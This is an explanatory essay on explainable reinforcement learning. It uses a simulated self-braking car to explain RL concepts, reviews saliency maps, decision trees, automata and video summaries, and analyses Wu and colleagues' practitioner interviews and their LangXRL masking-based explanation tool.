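# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents to users: plain language, user choice and methods that work across algorithms

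## Reinforcement-learning agents and why they are hard to explain

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used RL to play Go and Atari games, control robots and drive simulated cars. In most of this work a neural network makes the decisions, and nobody, including its builders, can tell from the network's thousands or millions of numbers why it picked one action over another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) gives the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly had no idea why the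 program had made the move until he went through its calculations. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that tries to make such behaviour understandable to people.

### A car that brakes for a pedestrian

*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated car trained to brake for a pedestrian who may step into the road. Each attempt, or episode, begins when the car detects a pedestrian while driving at 10 to 60 km/h. The pedestrian crosses in half of the training episodes and stays put in the rest. An episode ends when the car stops, the car passes the pedestrian, the pedestrian reaches the other side, or the car comes within three metres of a crossing pedestrian, which counts as a collision.

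The **state** is the situation on which the agent bases its choice. Here it consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position at each of the last five time steps, fifteen numbers in all. Strictly, these numbers are **observations**, the RL term for the partial information about the state that the agent receives. The full state also includes whether the pedestrian intends to cross, which no sensor measures.

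Every tenth of a second the car takes one of four **actions**: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². It then receives a **reward**, which the designers defined by a formula:

$$r_t = -(\alpha d_t^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v_t \;-\; (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian along the road, $\Delta v_t$ the speed lost in this step, $v_t$ the car's speed, and the last factor is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. With Chae and colleagues' weights (0.001, 0.1, 0.01 and 100), the car loses about 2.5 points for one step of full braking at 50 metres from the pedestrian but only 0.2 at 10 metres, and it loses 101 for a collision at 36 km/h. The first term discourages braking too early. The second penalises a fast collision more than a slow one, so slowing down still reduces the penalty when the car can no longer avoid the crash.

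The **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action based on its observations. A policy may always give the same action in the same state, or it may give each action a probability. A **trajectory** is a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. In one trajectory from the braking study, the car starts to slow about 20 metres from the pedestrian, brakes gently at first and then hard, and stops about 5 metres away.

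The **Q-value** of an action is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The braking car uses a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-values of all four actions. Its policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Other algorithms train a network that outputs action probabilities directly, so an explanation tool may have no Q-values to use.

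### Why a classifier is easier

An image classifier labels each picture independently, so a local explanation of a label only needs to identify the parts of the picture, or the stages of processing, that produced it. Explaining the car's actions requires more than this.

Suppose the car brakes gently at 20 metres. Braking brings no immediate gain, and the reward formula gives it a small penalty. The car brakes because it would otherwise have collided a second or two later. An explanation therefore has to refer to a possible future that the recording does not show.

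The action also changes what the agent receives next. If the car brakes hard at 8 metres, that is partly because it braked only gently at 20, and an explanation based only on the current camera image would miss this. Dazeley and colleagues say the main difference between RL and classification is that an RL agent is in its current state only because of the action it took in the previous one. They also see this as an opportunity, because a chain of such transitions can be used to build a kind of causal explanation that a single classified photograph can't provide.

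Memory also makes agents hard to explain. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* that a self-driving car needs camera images from several recent steps to tell which way a pedestrian is walking. The braking car's input includes its last five readings, so a person can at least look them up. Many other agents use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and updates it each time. These numbers have no labels, and the cause of a decision may be an image that left the screen long ago.

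Finally, anyone can check a classifier's output against the right answer, but onlookers usually do not know an RL agent's reward function. Someone on the pavement who sees the car keep its speed until it is 20 metres away might well mistake this for a fault, not knowing that the designers penalised early braking.

### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to classify XRL methods. But two distinctions come up repeatedly.

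Explanations differ in scope. A **local** explanation covers a single decision (why did the car brake just now?), and a **global** explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole (when does it brake for pedestrians?). Saulières adds an intermediate type that explains one stretch of behaviour, such as the car's whole approach to a crossing.

The other concerns where the explanation comes from. An agent has a **built-in** (or intrinsic) explanation if people can read its policy directly, for example because it is a short list of rules or an equation. The explanation is the policy itself, so it cannot misdescribe it. However, a policy simple enough to read may be too simple for the task, and Wu and colleagues object that the usual remedies, such as putting algebraic expressions into the rules, make the policy hard to read again. A **post-hoc** explanation comes from a separate method applied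 to a trained agent without changing it. The agent can then be as complicated as the task requires, but the explanation can misdescribe it. **Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the decision.

### What the methods produce

A **saliency map** is a heat map over the agent's input image, brightest where the image mattered most to the decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues made such maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network on the altered frame and measured how much its scores for the possible actions changed, then repeated this across the frame. For the car, a bright patch over the pedestrian would show that the pedestrian affected the choice, but not whether the pedestrian's distance, movement or mere presence mattered.

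People tend to fill that gap by guessing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Maps often light up around a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the bright area did not move with the gap. They advise using saliency maps to find hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

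A **surrogate decision tree** imitates the original policy with a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state ("is the pedestrian less than 15 metres away?") that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build one with an algorithm called VIPER. It collects states by running the neural policy at first and the latest tree after that, and labels each state with the action the neural policy would take there. It then fits a new tree to all the data collected so far, giving more weight to states where, according to the network's Q-values, a wrong action would lose more reward. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played the video game Pong perfectly when given the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the screen image. They were designed so that a computer could prove safety properties, and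 they can be hard for people to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree, but that no person could work through a deep tree unaided.

A **finite automaton**, or finite-state machine, suits agents with memory. It is a diagram with a limited number of internal states, each tied to an action, and arrows that show which observation moves the agent from one state to another. For the car, the states might be "cruise", "ease off" and "stop". In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extracted such diagrams from Atari agents. They forced the network's memory and observations into a limited set of codes, recorded which code followed which, and merged the redundant ones. The diagram for an agent with a perfect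 score at Pong had three states and ten kinds of observation. The diagram for Bowling had only one kind of observation, which means that the agent ignored the screen and ran through a fixed series of moves. This is hard to tell from watching it play.

The technique has drawbacks. In Breakout, the converted network scored 423 at best, against 773 for the original, because the codes failed to capture some rare but critical moments. The codes also have no names, so somebody still has to work out what "state 2" means. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) note in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging may also combine states with different meanings and so hide how the policy works.

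A **video summary** shows the agent in action and leaves the interpretation to the viewer. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It runs the agent in simulation and scores each state by the gap between its best and its worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

It then keeps the highest-scoring moments, along with what came just before and after. In the original experiments, this produced five clips of 40 steps each. On an empty stretch of road, the car's four actions lead to about the same total reward, so the score is low. The score peaks in the last tenth of a second when full braking can still prevent a collision. With the braking study's numbers, a car at 50 km/h reaches that point between 13 and 14 metres from the pedestrian, and the gap between the actions' totals there is most of the 100-point collision penalty.

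In an experiment with 40 people and three Pac-Man agents of different skill, participants picked the better of two agents more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the opening minutes of play. But the scores come from the agent's own Q-values, so, as Amir and Amir acknowledge, a poor agent may misjudge which moments matter. A car that had never learned that pedestrians are a danger would give its worst failures a low score, and the summary might leave them out.

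### Who is asking

**Developers** want to know why the agent fails and what to change. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose testing explanation methods on agents with deliberately planted faults. One fault, meant for a treasure-hunting game, is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The same mistake would be fatal in the braking car. At 60 km/h the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so it must begin full braking about 17 metres from the pedestrian to stay outside the three-metre limit. If it does not brake at that point, it will hit the pedestrian eight or nine steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalty for the collision is more than 90 points. With 0.3, it is less than a hundredth of a point, while the penalty for a single step of full braking is about 0.4. The car would therefore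 keep its speed until it could no longer stop. The program would run without an error message, and a saliency map might highlight the pedestrian even though the car had failed to brake in time.

**Domain experts** know the field in which the agent works but usually not the network. For the car, this could be a road-safety engineer, who would ask whether its behaviour is sound by professional standards, such as whether it leaves enough margin on a wet road and treats a pedestrian from the far side like one from the near side. Such questions lead to others, which a fixed picture or text cannot answer. Rachum and colleagues cite interviews with 26 medical and policy researchers about explanations of AI systems. All but one said that being unable to converse with the explanation was a main frustration.

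**End users** have to decide whether to rely on the agent, often within seconds and with no interest in how it works. Dazeley and colleagues note the complaint that AI researchers build explanation systems mostly for debugging and treat these users as an afterthought. One practitioner whom Wu and colleagues interviewed illustrated the end user's problem with the example of a car that keeps its speed while a pedestrian is crossing. Either the car has calculated that the two cannot collide, or it has failed to take the pedestrian into account. The driver cannot tell which, and in the second case has to brake.

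## Where the design principles come from

The example of the car and the crossing pedestrian comes from interviews that Wu and colleagues held before they built LangXRL, their explanation tool for RL agents. Most XRL papers don't involve users. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which only 16 included a user study. Wu and colleagues interviewed practitioners to find out what they use explanations for and why existing tools disappoint them, then turned the answers into four design strategies for XRL tools.

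### The interviews

The ten participants, four women and six men with an average age of 31, all used XRL methods frequently in their work. They worked in recommender systems, game AI, RL research, autonomous driving and wind farm control. Each took part in a semi-structured, 30-minute interview by video call. The interviewers asked what they wanted from XRL, which methods they used, what they thought of those methods and how they would improve them.

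Wu and colleagues then used thematic analysis, a standard way of sorting interview statements into recurring themes. Two researchers labelled the transcripts separately, then discussed their labels until they agreed. For several complaints they also examined the tool itself, so some of the causes they name are their own technical diagnosis.

### What the practitioners wanted

One goal was to **detect abnormal behaviour**. Engineers usually watch the agent and pick out decisions that look irrational. But a strange decision may be a mistake or a good move that no human would have thought of, like AlphaGo's move 37. Participants hoped an explanation would show whether the decision had a convincing reason behind it.

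Another was to **assess limitations**, meaning weaknesses in the agent's design or training that go beyond a single bad decision. One participant's self-driving car kept hitting other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that it was treating the roundabout as an intersection and could not find the traffic lights, so the team added a special module for roundabouts. Another participant trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, and a saliency map showed the agent focusing on useless background. The developer suspected a misleading intrinsic reward (an extra reward that designers add to guide learning) and changed the algorithm, after which the agent improved. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps this way, to form hypotheses that are then tested.

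The practitioners also wanted to **support end users**, especially by giving them appropriate trust, which means relying on the agent where it performs well and not where it performs badly. Participants said that users feel safer when they see an explanation and agree with it, and can override a decision that has no reasonable explanation. This only works if the explanation is faithful, because a plausible but false one would persuade a driver not to brake when they should.

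### The four pitfalls

Wu and colleagues grouped the participants' complaints into four pitfalls.

**Simplism** is their name for explanations that summarise what the agent did and leave out the reasoning. They trace it to surrogate models that are too simple to imitate the agent properly. One participant's decision tree, of the kind VIPER builds, often produced explanations such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", which told the developer nothing new. When the units did something more sophisticated, the explanation was obviously wrong.

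**Parochialism** means that a method works in some situations and fails in new ones. One participant's tool for a DQN agent that played Atari games worked on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge but not in all games, because it assumed that every feature of the state could be reduced to a yes-or-no value. Another participant's tool, which its developers had trained on only a few examples, explained some of a recommender system's choices correctly and others wrongly.

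**Subjectivism** means that the explanation reflects a human observer's guess about the agent. One participant's tool explained that a car had accelerated because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The participant did not believe that the policy could reason like this, and suspected that the car sped up because the road went downhill. The tool had learned from pairs of actions and explanations written by people who watched the agent. This training teaches the tool what a person would say about an action, but does not tie the explanation to the network that chose the action. Another participant noticed that the tool gave similar explanations in two similar situations although the agent had done opposite things. Developers who believe such explanations will overestimate the agent and miss its limits.

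**Formalism** covers explanations that are too abstract or mathematical for their users. One participant had to explain how saliency maps work every time they showed one to end users, and even users who knew the technique could not tell how the highlighted objects affected the decision. Another participant feared that users without the patience or background to follow an explanation would simply believe it.

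Practitioners outside RL have made similar complaints. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports on 42 interviews about machine learning in general. Four interviewees said explanation tools are hard to use with customers or managers because reading the output takes technical knowledge. Three distrusted the tools because the explanations did not always make sense, and one of these three saw them get worse as the model used more input features. Only one of the 42 reported using explanation techniques in production to increase trust.

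### The four strategies

In response to the goals and pitfalls, Wu and colleagues propose that XRL tools should:

1. truthfully reflect the agent's reasoning process;
2. present explanations in an easily understood format, such as natural language;
3. suit all scenarios and work for most RL algorithms;
4. be interactive, so that users can choose what they want to learn about the agent.

| Pitfall | Cause | Goals it harms | Strategy against it |
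|---|---|---|---|
| Simplism | A simple model imitates the agent | Detecting abnormal behaviour, supporting end users | Truthful reasoning |
| Parochialism | Limited model capacity or training data, unrealistic assumptions | Detecting abnormal behaviour, supporting end users | All scenarios, most algorithms |
| Subjectivism | Training on explanations written by observers | Assessing limitations, supporting end users | Truthful reasoning |
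| Formalism | Abstract or mathematical format | Supporting end users | Easily understood format |

Wu and colleagues argue that interactivity serves all three goals, since users who can pick the cases that interest them will find problems more precisely. It is not in the table because they do not propose it as a remedy for any one pitfall. They also mention complaints that earlier researchers focused on algorithms and neglected the user interface.

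Explaining an agent in natural language avoids formalism but not the other pitfalls. The useless sentence about Unit A and the doubtful story about the traffic light, for example, were both in plain English.

The strategy against parochialism combines two demands: that a tool work in new situations and that it work across training algorithms. In the interviews, parochialism is about new situations, such as the same kind of agent in another game or the same recommender system with other items. Neither participant complained that a tool had failed because the agent had been trained with a different algorithm. A tool can meet one demand without the other. HIGHLIGHTS can score any state that a DQN agent reaches, but not the states of an agent without Q-values. A surrogate tree fitted only to recorded observations and actions can imitate an agent trained by any algorithm, but it may be wrong in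 situations missing from the recordings. The paper's only evidence of a problem across algorithms comes from the later user test, where the comparison tool explained DQN agents poorly.

### How strong the evidence is

Ten interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Each of the ten participants appears under exactly one pitfall in the published account: three under simplism, three under subjectivism, and two each under parochialism and formalism. The pitfalls also match the kinds of tool the participants used. For example, simplism came from surrogate models and subjectivism from tools trained on human explanations. The list of pitfalls may therefore depend heavily on who took part. Someone who used video summaries might have added a fifth by complaining that the clips left out the agent's worst failures.

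All ten participants already used XRL methods frequently. People who had tried such tools and given up, or had never seen a reason to start, might have had more basic objections. Wu and colleagues also did not interview any end users at this stage, so everything in the study about end users' needs, including the whole case against formalism, comes from developers describing their customers. Puzzlingly, one participant appears in the write-up as the developer of a recommender system and is then quoted about a failure at a roundabout.

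The interviewers later built a tool themselves, which gave them a reason to hear requests for the kind of tool they had in mind. In the quotations from the interviews, nobody asks for natural language or interactive controls, the two most visible features of LangXRL. Both may still be good ideas, but the interviews are better evidence of the problems with existing tools than of the need for the proposed solution.

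Small preparatory studies are normal for this kind of work. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) began with interviews of five Microsoft developers, all experienced with the same software framework. Larger studies often select participants in a similar way. The 26 interviews that Rachum and colleagues cite, from *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), also lasted 30 minutes each, and all the participants already used explanation methods in their work. *Position* (2026) describes a survey that asked 34 researchers and practitioners about one recent project each, including whom the explanation was for and how far it achieved its purpose. It is harder to answer such questions with a general complaint than it is to answer Wu and colleagues' question about attitudes to XRL that way.

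### Requirements from other researchers

Other researchers have reached partly similar requirements without these interviews. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of explainable artificial intelligence for human-aligned conversational explanations*, object that most explanation methods only describe how one input led to one decision. They propose several levels of explanation, which they adapted from research on animal behaviour. For a car more capable than the braking car of Chae and colleagues, the levels might look like this:

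- **Reaction:** there is a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.
- **Disposition:** the car is currently putting safety ahead of arriving on time.
- **Social:** the car predicts that the pedestrian will step into the road.
- **Cultural:** people expect drivers to give way here.

In their work on RL, Dazeley and colleagues suggest presenting these levels in a conversation that starts with the most general explanation and adds detail until the user is satisfied. This agrees with the strategy of letting users choose, as do Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) in *ASQ-IT*. They complain that most XRL methods produce a fixed explanation based on their developers' intuition about what needs explaining.

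However, Dazeley and colleagues also want explanations to cover goals, predictions and social expectations, which Wu and colleagues' strategies do not mention. This risks subjectivism, as when the tool in the traffic-light example attributed a prediction and a worry to a car that probably had neither. A higher-level explanation can be faithful only if the agent computes something at that level. Dazeley and colleagues allow for this with a simplified version of their framework for agents with a single preset goal, such as the braking car. This version covers only what the agent perceives, what it does and what results.

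In the survey and position paper *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Retzlaff, Das and colleagues divide an agent's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and set different requirements for each. They share many of the interviewees' worries. Comparing methods, they note that policy summaries can oversimplify, that saliency maps can create false trust, and that non-experts find text easy to understand. But they reject a single solution for everyone. RL experts can cope with long and complex explanations during development, domain experts must be able to judge the agent during evaluation, and end users need something short and fast. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), based on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, likewise found that needs depend on a person's role and the stage of the project. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable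 Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) goes further and recommends working out the requirements afresh for each system and the people around it.

Retzlaff and colleagues also say that development is the one phase in which explanations don't need to be interactive, because simpler methods take less effort. Wu and colleagues don't make this exception, although most of their evidence comes from developers. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) gives a reason to side with Wu and colleagues: RL development is itself interactive, with a tighter feedback loop between researcher and model than in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Retzlaff and colleagues themselves recommend that the development phase include tools that let developers ask a policy questions such as "when do you do X?".

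The four strategies omit some requirements. Retzlaff and colleagues want developers to be able to compare explanations across versions of an agent, and want deployed agents to signal uncertainty, perhaps with a warning light. They also want explanations to be fast, since one that arrives several seconds late is useless to someone who may have to take over a car. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that explanations for developers should be actionable, meaning they should help improve the policy. The roundabout explanation did this, but an explanation can be truthful and easy to read without showing how to improve the policy.

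### Where the strategies conflict

**Faithful detail makes explanations harder to read.** The braking car's decision depends on fifteen numbers, and any of their 32,767 combinations might matter. Even for this small agent, a complete account of which changes would alter the decision is too long to read. "The car braked because a pedestrian was ahead" is easy to understand, but it leaves out the car's speed, which may have mattered just as much. Dazeley and colleagues cite a study of 124 non-experts, who understood an agent better when given explanations of both its perception and its behaviour than when given one or neither. The combined explanation also took disproportionately more mental effort.

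LangXRL has the same difficulty. It names only the strongest cause of a decision, and Wu and colleagues concede that another cause may have almost the same influence. Despite this simplification, participants in their user test found LangXRL slightly harder to understand than the comparison tool, with a median rating of 4.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the extra components that highlight the agent's history.

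**Broad coverage limits depth.** A tool that works with most RL algorithms can rely only on what most agents have in common, which is little more than observations and actions. A DQN agent's Q-values also show whether gentle braking was clearly the best choice or almost tied with full braking. Without them, a tool that has only the chosen action needs further tests to distinguish the two cases. Covering many situations also makes an explanation longer. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that a text description of a policy may be helpful when it fills one page, but that nobody can work through many pages of it. Shortening the text means merging situations that the agent treats differently, which leads back to simplism.

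**User control takes effort.** Suppose a developer wants to see whether the braking car still brakes when its inputs change, and tries ten alternative values for each of the fifteen inputs. That makes 150 changes to a single input and 10,500 to a pair. A developer with a hypothesis can go straight to the relevant changes, but a newcomer may not know where to start, as happened to some participants in the LangXRL test. Users can also create impossible situations. Changing the pedestrian's position in only one of the five readings might make the pedestrian jump ten metres in a tenth of a second. The network would still choose an action, but it would reveal little about how the car behaves on a real road.

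End users have even less time for such experiments. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend giving these users explanations on demand and letting them switch explanations off. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres in the second it takes to read a short sentence. By the braking study's numbers, full braking has to begin at about that distance.

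## Finding the causes of a decision

To find the causes of a decision, LangXRL removes one object from the agent's input, reruns the agent's policy and measures how much the decision changes. Wu and colleagues argue that this avoids simplism and subjectivism, because the answer comes from the network that made the decision.

### Masking one object

Chae and colleagues' braking car receives fifteen numbers as input, so there is no picture to remove anything from. Suppose instead that the car has a camera and can only brake or keep its speed, and that its policy currently gives braking a probability of 0.9.

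LangXRL first runs Mask R-CNN, a neural network that finds the objects in an image and outputs a mask for each. A mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the object and a 0 everywhere else. LangXRL multiplies the camera image, pixel by pixel, by one minus the pedestrian's mask, which turns the pedestrian black and leaves the rest alone. It then runs the policy on the same history of observations, with the altered image in place of the latest one. The influence of object $i$ at time $t$ is the distance between the two results:

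$$I_t^i = D_{JS}\left[\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tau_t^{-i})\right]$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the observation history, $\tau_t^{-i}$ is the same history with object $i$ masked, and $\pi(\cdot\mid\tau)$ stands for the probabilities of all the actions. $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D_{JS}[P\,\|\,Q] = \tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

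It is 0 if masking changes nothing, and $\ln 2$ nats (about 0.693) if the two distributions have no action in common. The formula needs action probabilities, which not every algorithm provides.

Say that the probability of braking falls from 0.9 to 0.2 with the pedestrian masked. The average distribution $M$ then gives braking 0.55 and keeping speed 0.45, and the influence is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.55}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.45}\right)+\tfrac12\left(0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.55}+0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.45}\right)\approx 0.275 \text{ nats.}$$

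Masking a roadside tree only lowers the probability to 0.88, giving an influence of about 0.0005. Masking the pedestrian changes the probability 35 times as much, but the pedestrian's influence is more than 500 times as large, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Weak influences therefore score close to zero, which helps identify a main cause but hides cases where many small influences add up.

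### Tracing influence back in time

Objects can also affect the car indirectly. For example, a cyclist pulls out in front of a van, the van brakes, and the car behind it brakes too. Masking the cyclist in the car's own camera image would not reveal this effect. Wu and colleagues therefore build an influence graph with one layer per time step and one node per object in each layer. An arrow runs from one object to another in the next layer if masking the first changes the second's behaviour by more than a set threshold. The arrow's weight is the influence value.

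To find how much an earlier object contributed to a later decision, LangXRL calculates the maximum flow between them. This is a classic problem in algorithm design: if every arrow were a pipe and its weight the pipe's capacity, how much water could run from one node to the other? Suppose the arrows have these weights:

| Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|
| cyclist → van | 0.30 |
| van → car | 0.20 |
| cyclist → taxi | 0.05 |
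| taxi → car | 0.10 |

The route through the van can carry 0.20 and the route through the taxi 0.05, so the cyclist's influence on the car is 0.25. LangXRL uses these influence values to highlight important moments in the agent's history. To build the explanation, it picks the object with the greatest influence and follows the path with the largest total weight. Here that path runs from the cyclist through the van to the car, with a total weight of 0.50, compared with 0.15 through the taxi.

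The graph also saves time. Masking every object at every earlier step, for every decision, takes on the order of $kT^2$ operations for $k$ objects and $T$ time steps. Wu and colleagues say the graph takes on the order of $kT$, but that seems to count only the masked images. Each image must also go through the policy of every object it might influence, which makes $k^2T$ runs. With 20 objects and 1,000 steps, the graph still reduces 20 million runs to 400,000.

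But A can influence B, and B can influence C, without A influencing C. The cyclist may have made the van move left, while the car reacted only to the van's brake lights. Both arrows would be strong, so LangXRL would list the cyclist as a cause even though the car would have braked anyway.

### From the graph to a sentence

LangXRL also looks for a result of the decision by masking the agent and checking which other object's behaviour changes most in the next step. A fixed template then combines the cause and the result: *I observed [the cause and what it was doing], so I [decision] to [change in the affected object]*. In Wu and colleagues' example, a car observes a pedestrian moving to the right, so it brakes to avoid them.

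The masking experiment supports only part of that sentence, that the pedestrian's presence mattered. LangXRL gets "moving to the right" by tracking the pedestrian's position over time, and never tests whether the car would have braked for someone standing still. The words "to avoid" also present an effect as a purpose, when the graph shows at best that the car's behaviour affected the pedestrian.

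The formula also doesn't show whether an observation made the chosen action more or less likely. Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.6 when it observes a green light and would brake with probability 0.99 without the light. The light scores 0.14 nats even though it made braking less likely. If nothing else scored higher, the template would produce "I observed a green light, so I brake". Checking the direction of the change would prevent this.

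### Where masking fails

**The masked image may be unlike anything the agent saw in training.** Atrey and colleagues point out that no real situation produces such an image, and that the network's output for it may mean little. The colour of the mask matters too. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, note that black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so blacking out an object there nearly deletes it. Blacking out a pedestrian on a sunlit street leaves a black figure of the same shape, and a self-driving car might well still brake for it.

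One alternative is to look for a real situation in which the agent acts differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared two ways of finding one, using 100 states from a simulated bike-sharing scheme. A generative model, which invents new states, produced plausible ones 82% of the time. The rest broke basic rules, for example by having a station hold more bikes than it has room for. Methods that searched only states the agent could reach produced plausible ones every time, but they need access to the simulator and took between 35 seconds and three minutes per explanation. The generative model took less than a millisecond per explanation, after more than half a day of training.

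To measure a direct influence, LangXRL masks only the latest observation. A pedestrian masked this way still appears in the earlier images, so an agent with memory may keep braking because of what it has stored. The pedestrian's influence will then look too small.

**Two causes can hide each other.** Suppose the car approaches a red light while a pedestrian crosses. If LangXRL masks either one, the car still brakes for the other. The probability of braking stays at 0.9, so both objects score 0. Masking both might lower it to 0.05, an influence of 0.43 nats, but LangXRL never masks two objects together, so it would name neither and might pick something trivial instead. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the single strongest cause with a list of all paths above a threshold that the user sets. This would help when each cause has a visible effect by itself, but here neither does. Testing pairs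 would help, and 20 objects make only 190 pairs, but testing groups of every size would mean testing about a million.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) looks for sets of variables that together caused an action. It builds a layered causal graph of the calculation that produces the policy, removes whatever is irrelevant to the question, and searches the rest for these sets. This requires a fully specified decision problem, which a driving agent with a camera does not have.

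Drawing an arrow into an object in LangXRL requires calculating how that object's action probabilities change. This works for other RL agents, but not for objects without a known policy. In the driving task that Wu and colleagues used, RL agents controlled the 150 vehicles, but the map also had 30 pedestrians. In the StarCraft II task, the game's built-in AI controlled the enemies. The formula gives no value for arrows into the pedestrians or these enemies, and Wu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained one. The gap affects their own example, since "to avoid the pedestrian" describes the car's effect on a pedestrian.

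*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) describes CEMA, a method that needs only a probabilistic model for simulating the situation forward. A model that predicts how people move could serve this purpose. CEMA simulates many alternative versions of events and identifies which factors made the difference to a self-driving car's decision. In the paper's tests, it found the right causes even with many other road users present. The explanations depend on how well the model predicts those road users.

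Wu and colleagues evaluated LangXRL with users but did not separately check whether the objects it names actually caused the car's decisions. This would be fairly easy to do in a simulator, for example by removing a pedestrian that LangXRL named and seeing whether the car behaves differently.

### The case against saliency maps

Masking an object and recording the change in the output is an established way to make saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues call it object saliency and include it in their experiments. The version they tested finds objects by matching them against stored pictures and measures the change in Q-values. LangXRL finds objects with Mask R-CNN and measures the change in action probabilities, but the principle is the same. Their argument against inferring causes from saliency maps therefore applies to LangXRL as well, even though Wu and colleagues present it as an improvement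 on several approaches, including saliency maps.

Besides mirroring the wall in Breakout, Atrey and colleagues ran two experiments with Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player's own figure, which suggests that the agent uses the score to find its way around the board. They changed the displayed score in four ways: occasionally resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the maps barely changed. The score therefore affected the agent, but the maps didn't show how, or when it made the agent play worse.

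The other experiment tested the impression that enemies light up when they come close, which would suggest that the agent has learned to spot nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no meaningful relation to its brightness. Moving enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should change the game itself so that it renders a new, consistent image. For the car, this would mean turning the pedestrian around in the simulator and checking whether the car still brakes. They also recommend stating in advance what the agent has supposedly learned and how it should behave if that is true, so that the experiment can prove the claim wrong.

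Several researchers have tried to improve the maps. *Explain Your Move* (2019) also argues that existing methods often highlight regions with no bearing on the chosen action. Its method, SARFA, scores a feature highly only if changing it affects the value of the chosen action relative to the others, and lowers the score if the change mostly affects other actions. In tests with chess, people found SARFA's maps easier to interpret. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to produce a map for each action, and reports that its maps were more faithful than those from five other methods in six environments.

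Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection to form and test their hypotheses. Huber's team used automatic tests to compare five masking and blurring methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. One test starts with a completely obscured screen and uncovers it bit by bit, starting with the pixels ranked highest in the map. If the map is right, the agent's original choice should quickly regain its high score. Another test replaces the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, which should change the map drastically. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did comparatively badly when only the output layer was random, which is worrying because that layer turns the network's calculations into actions.

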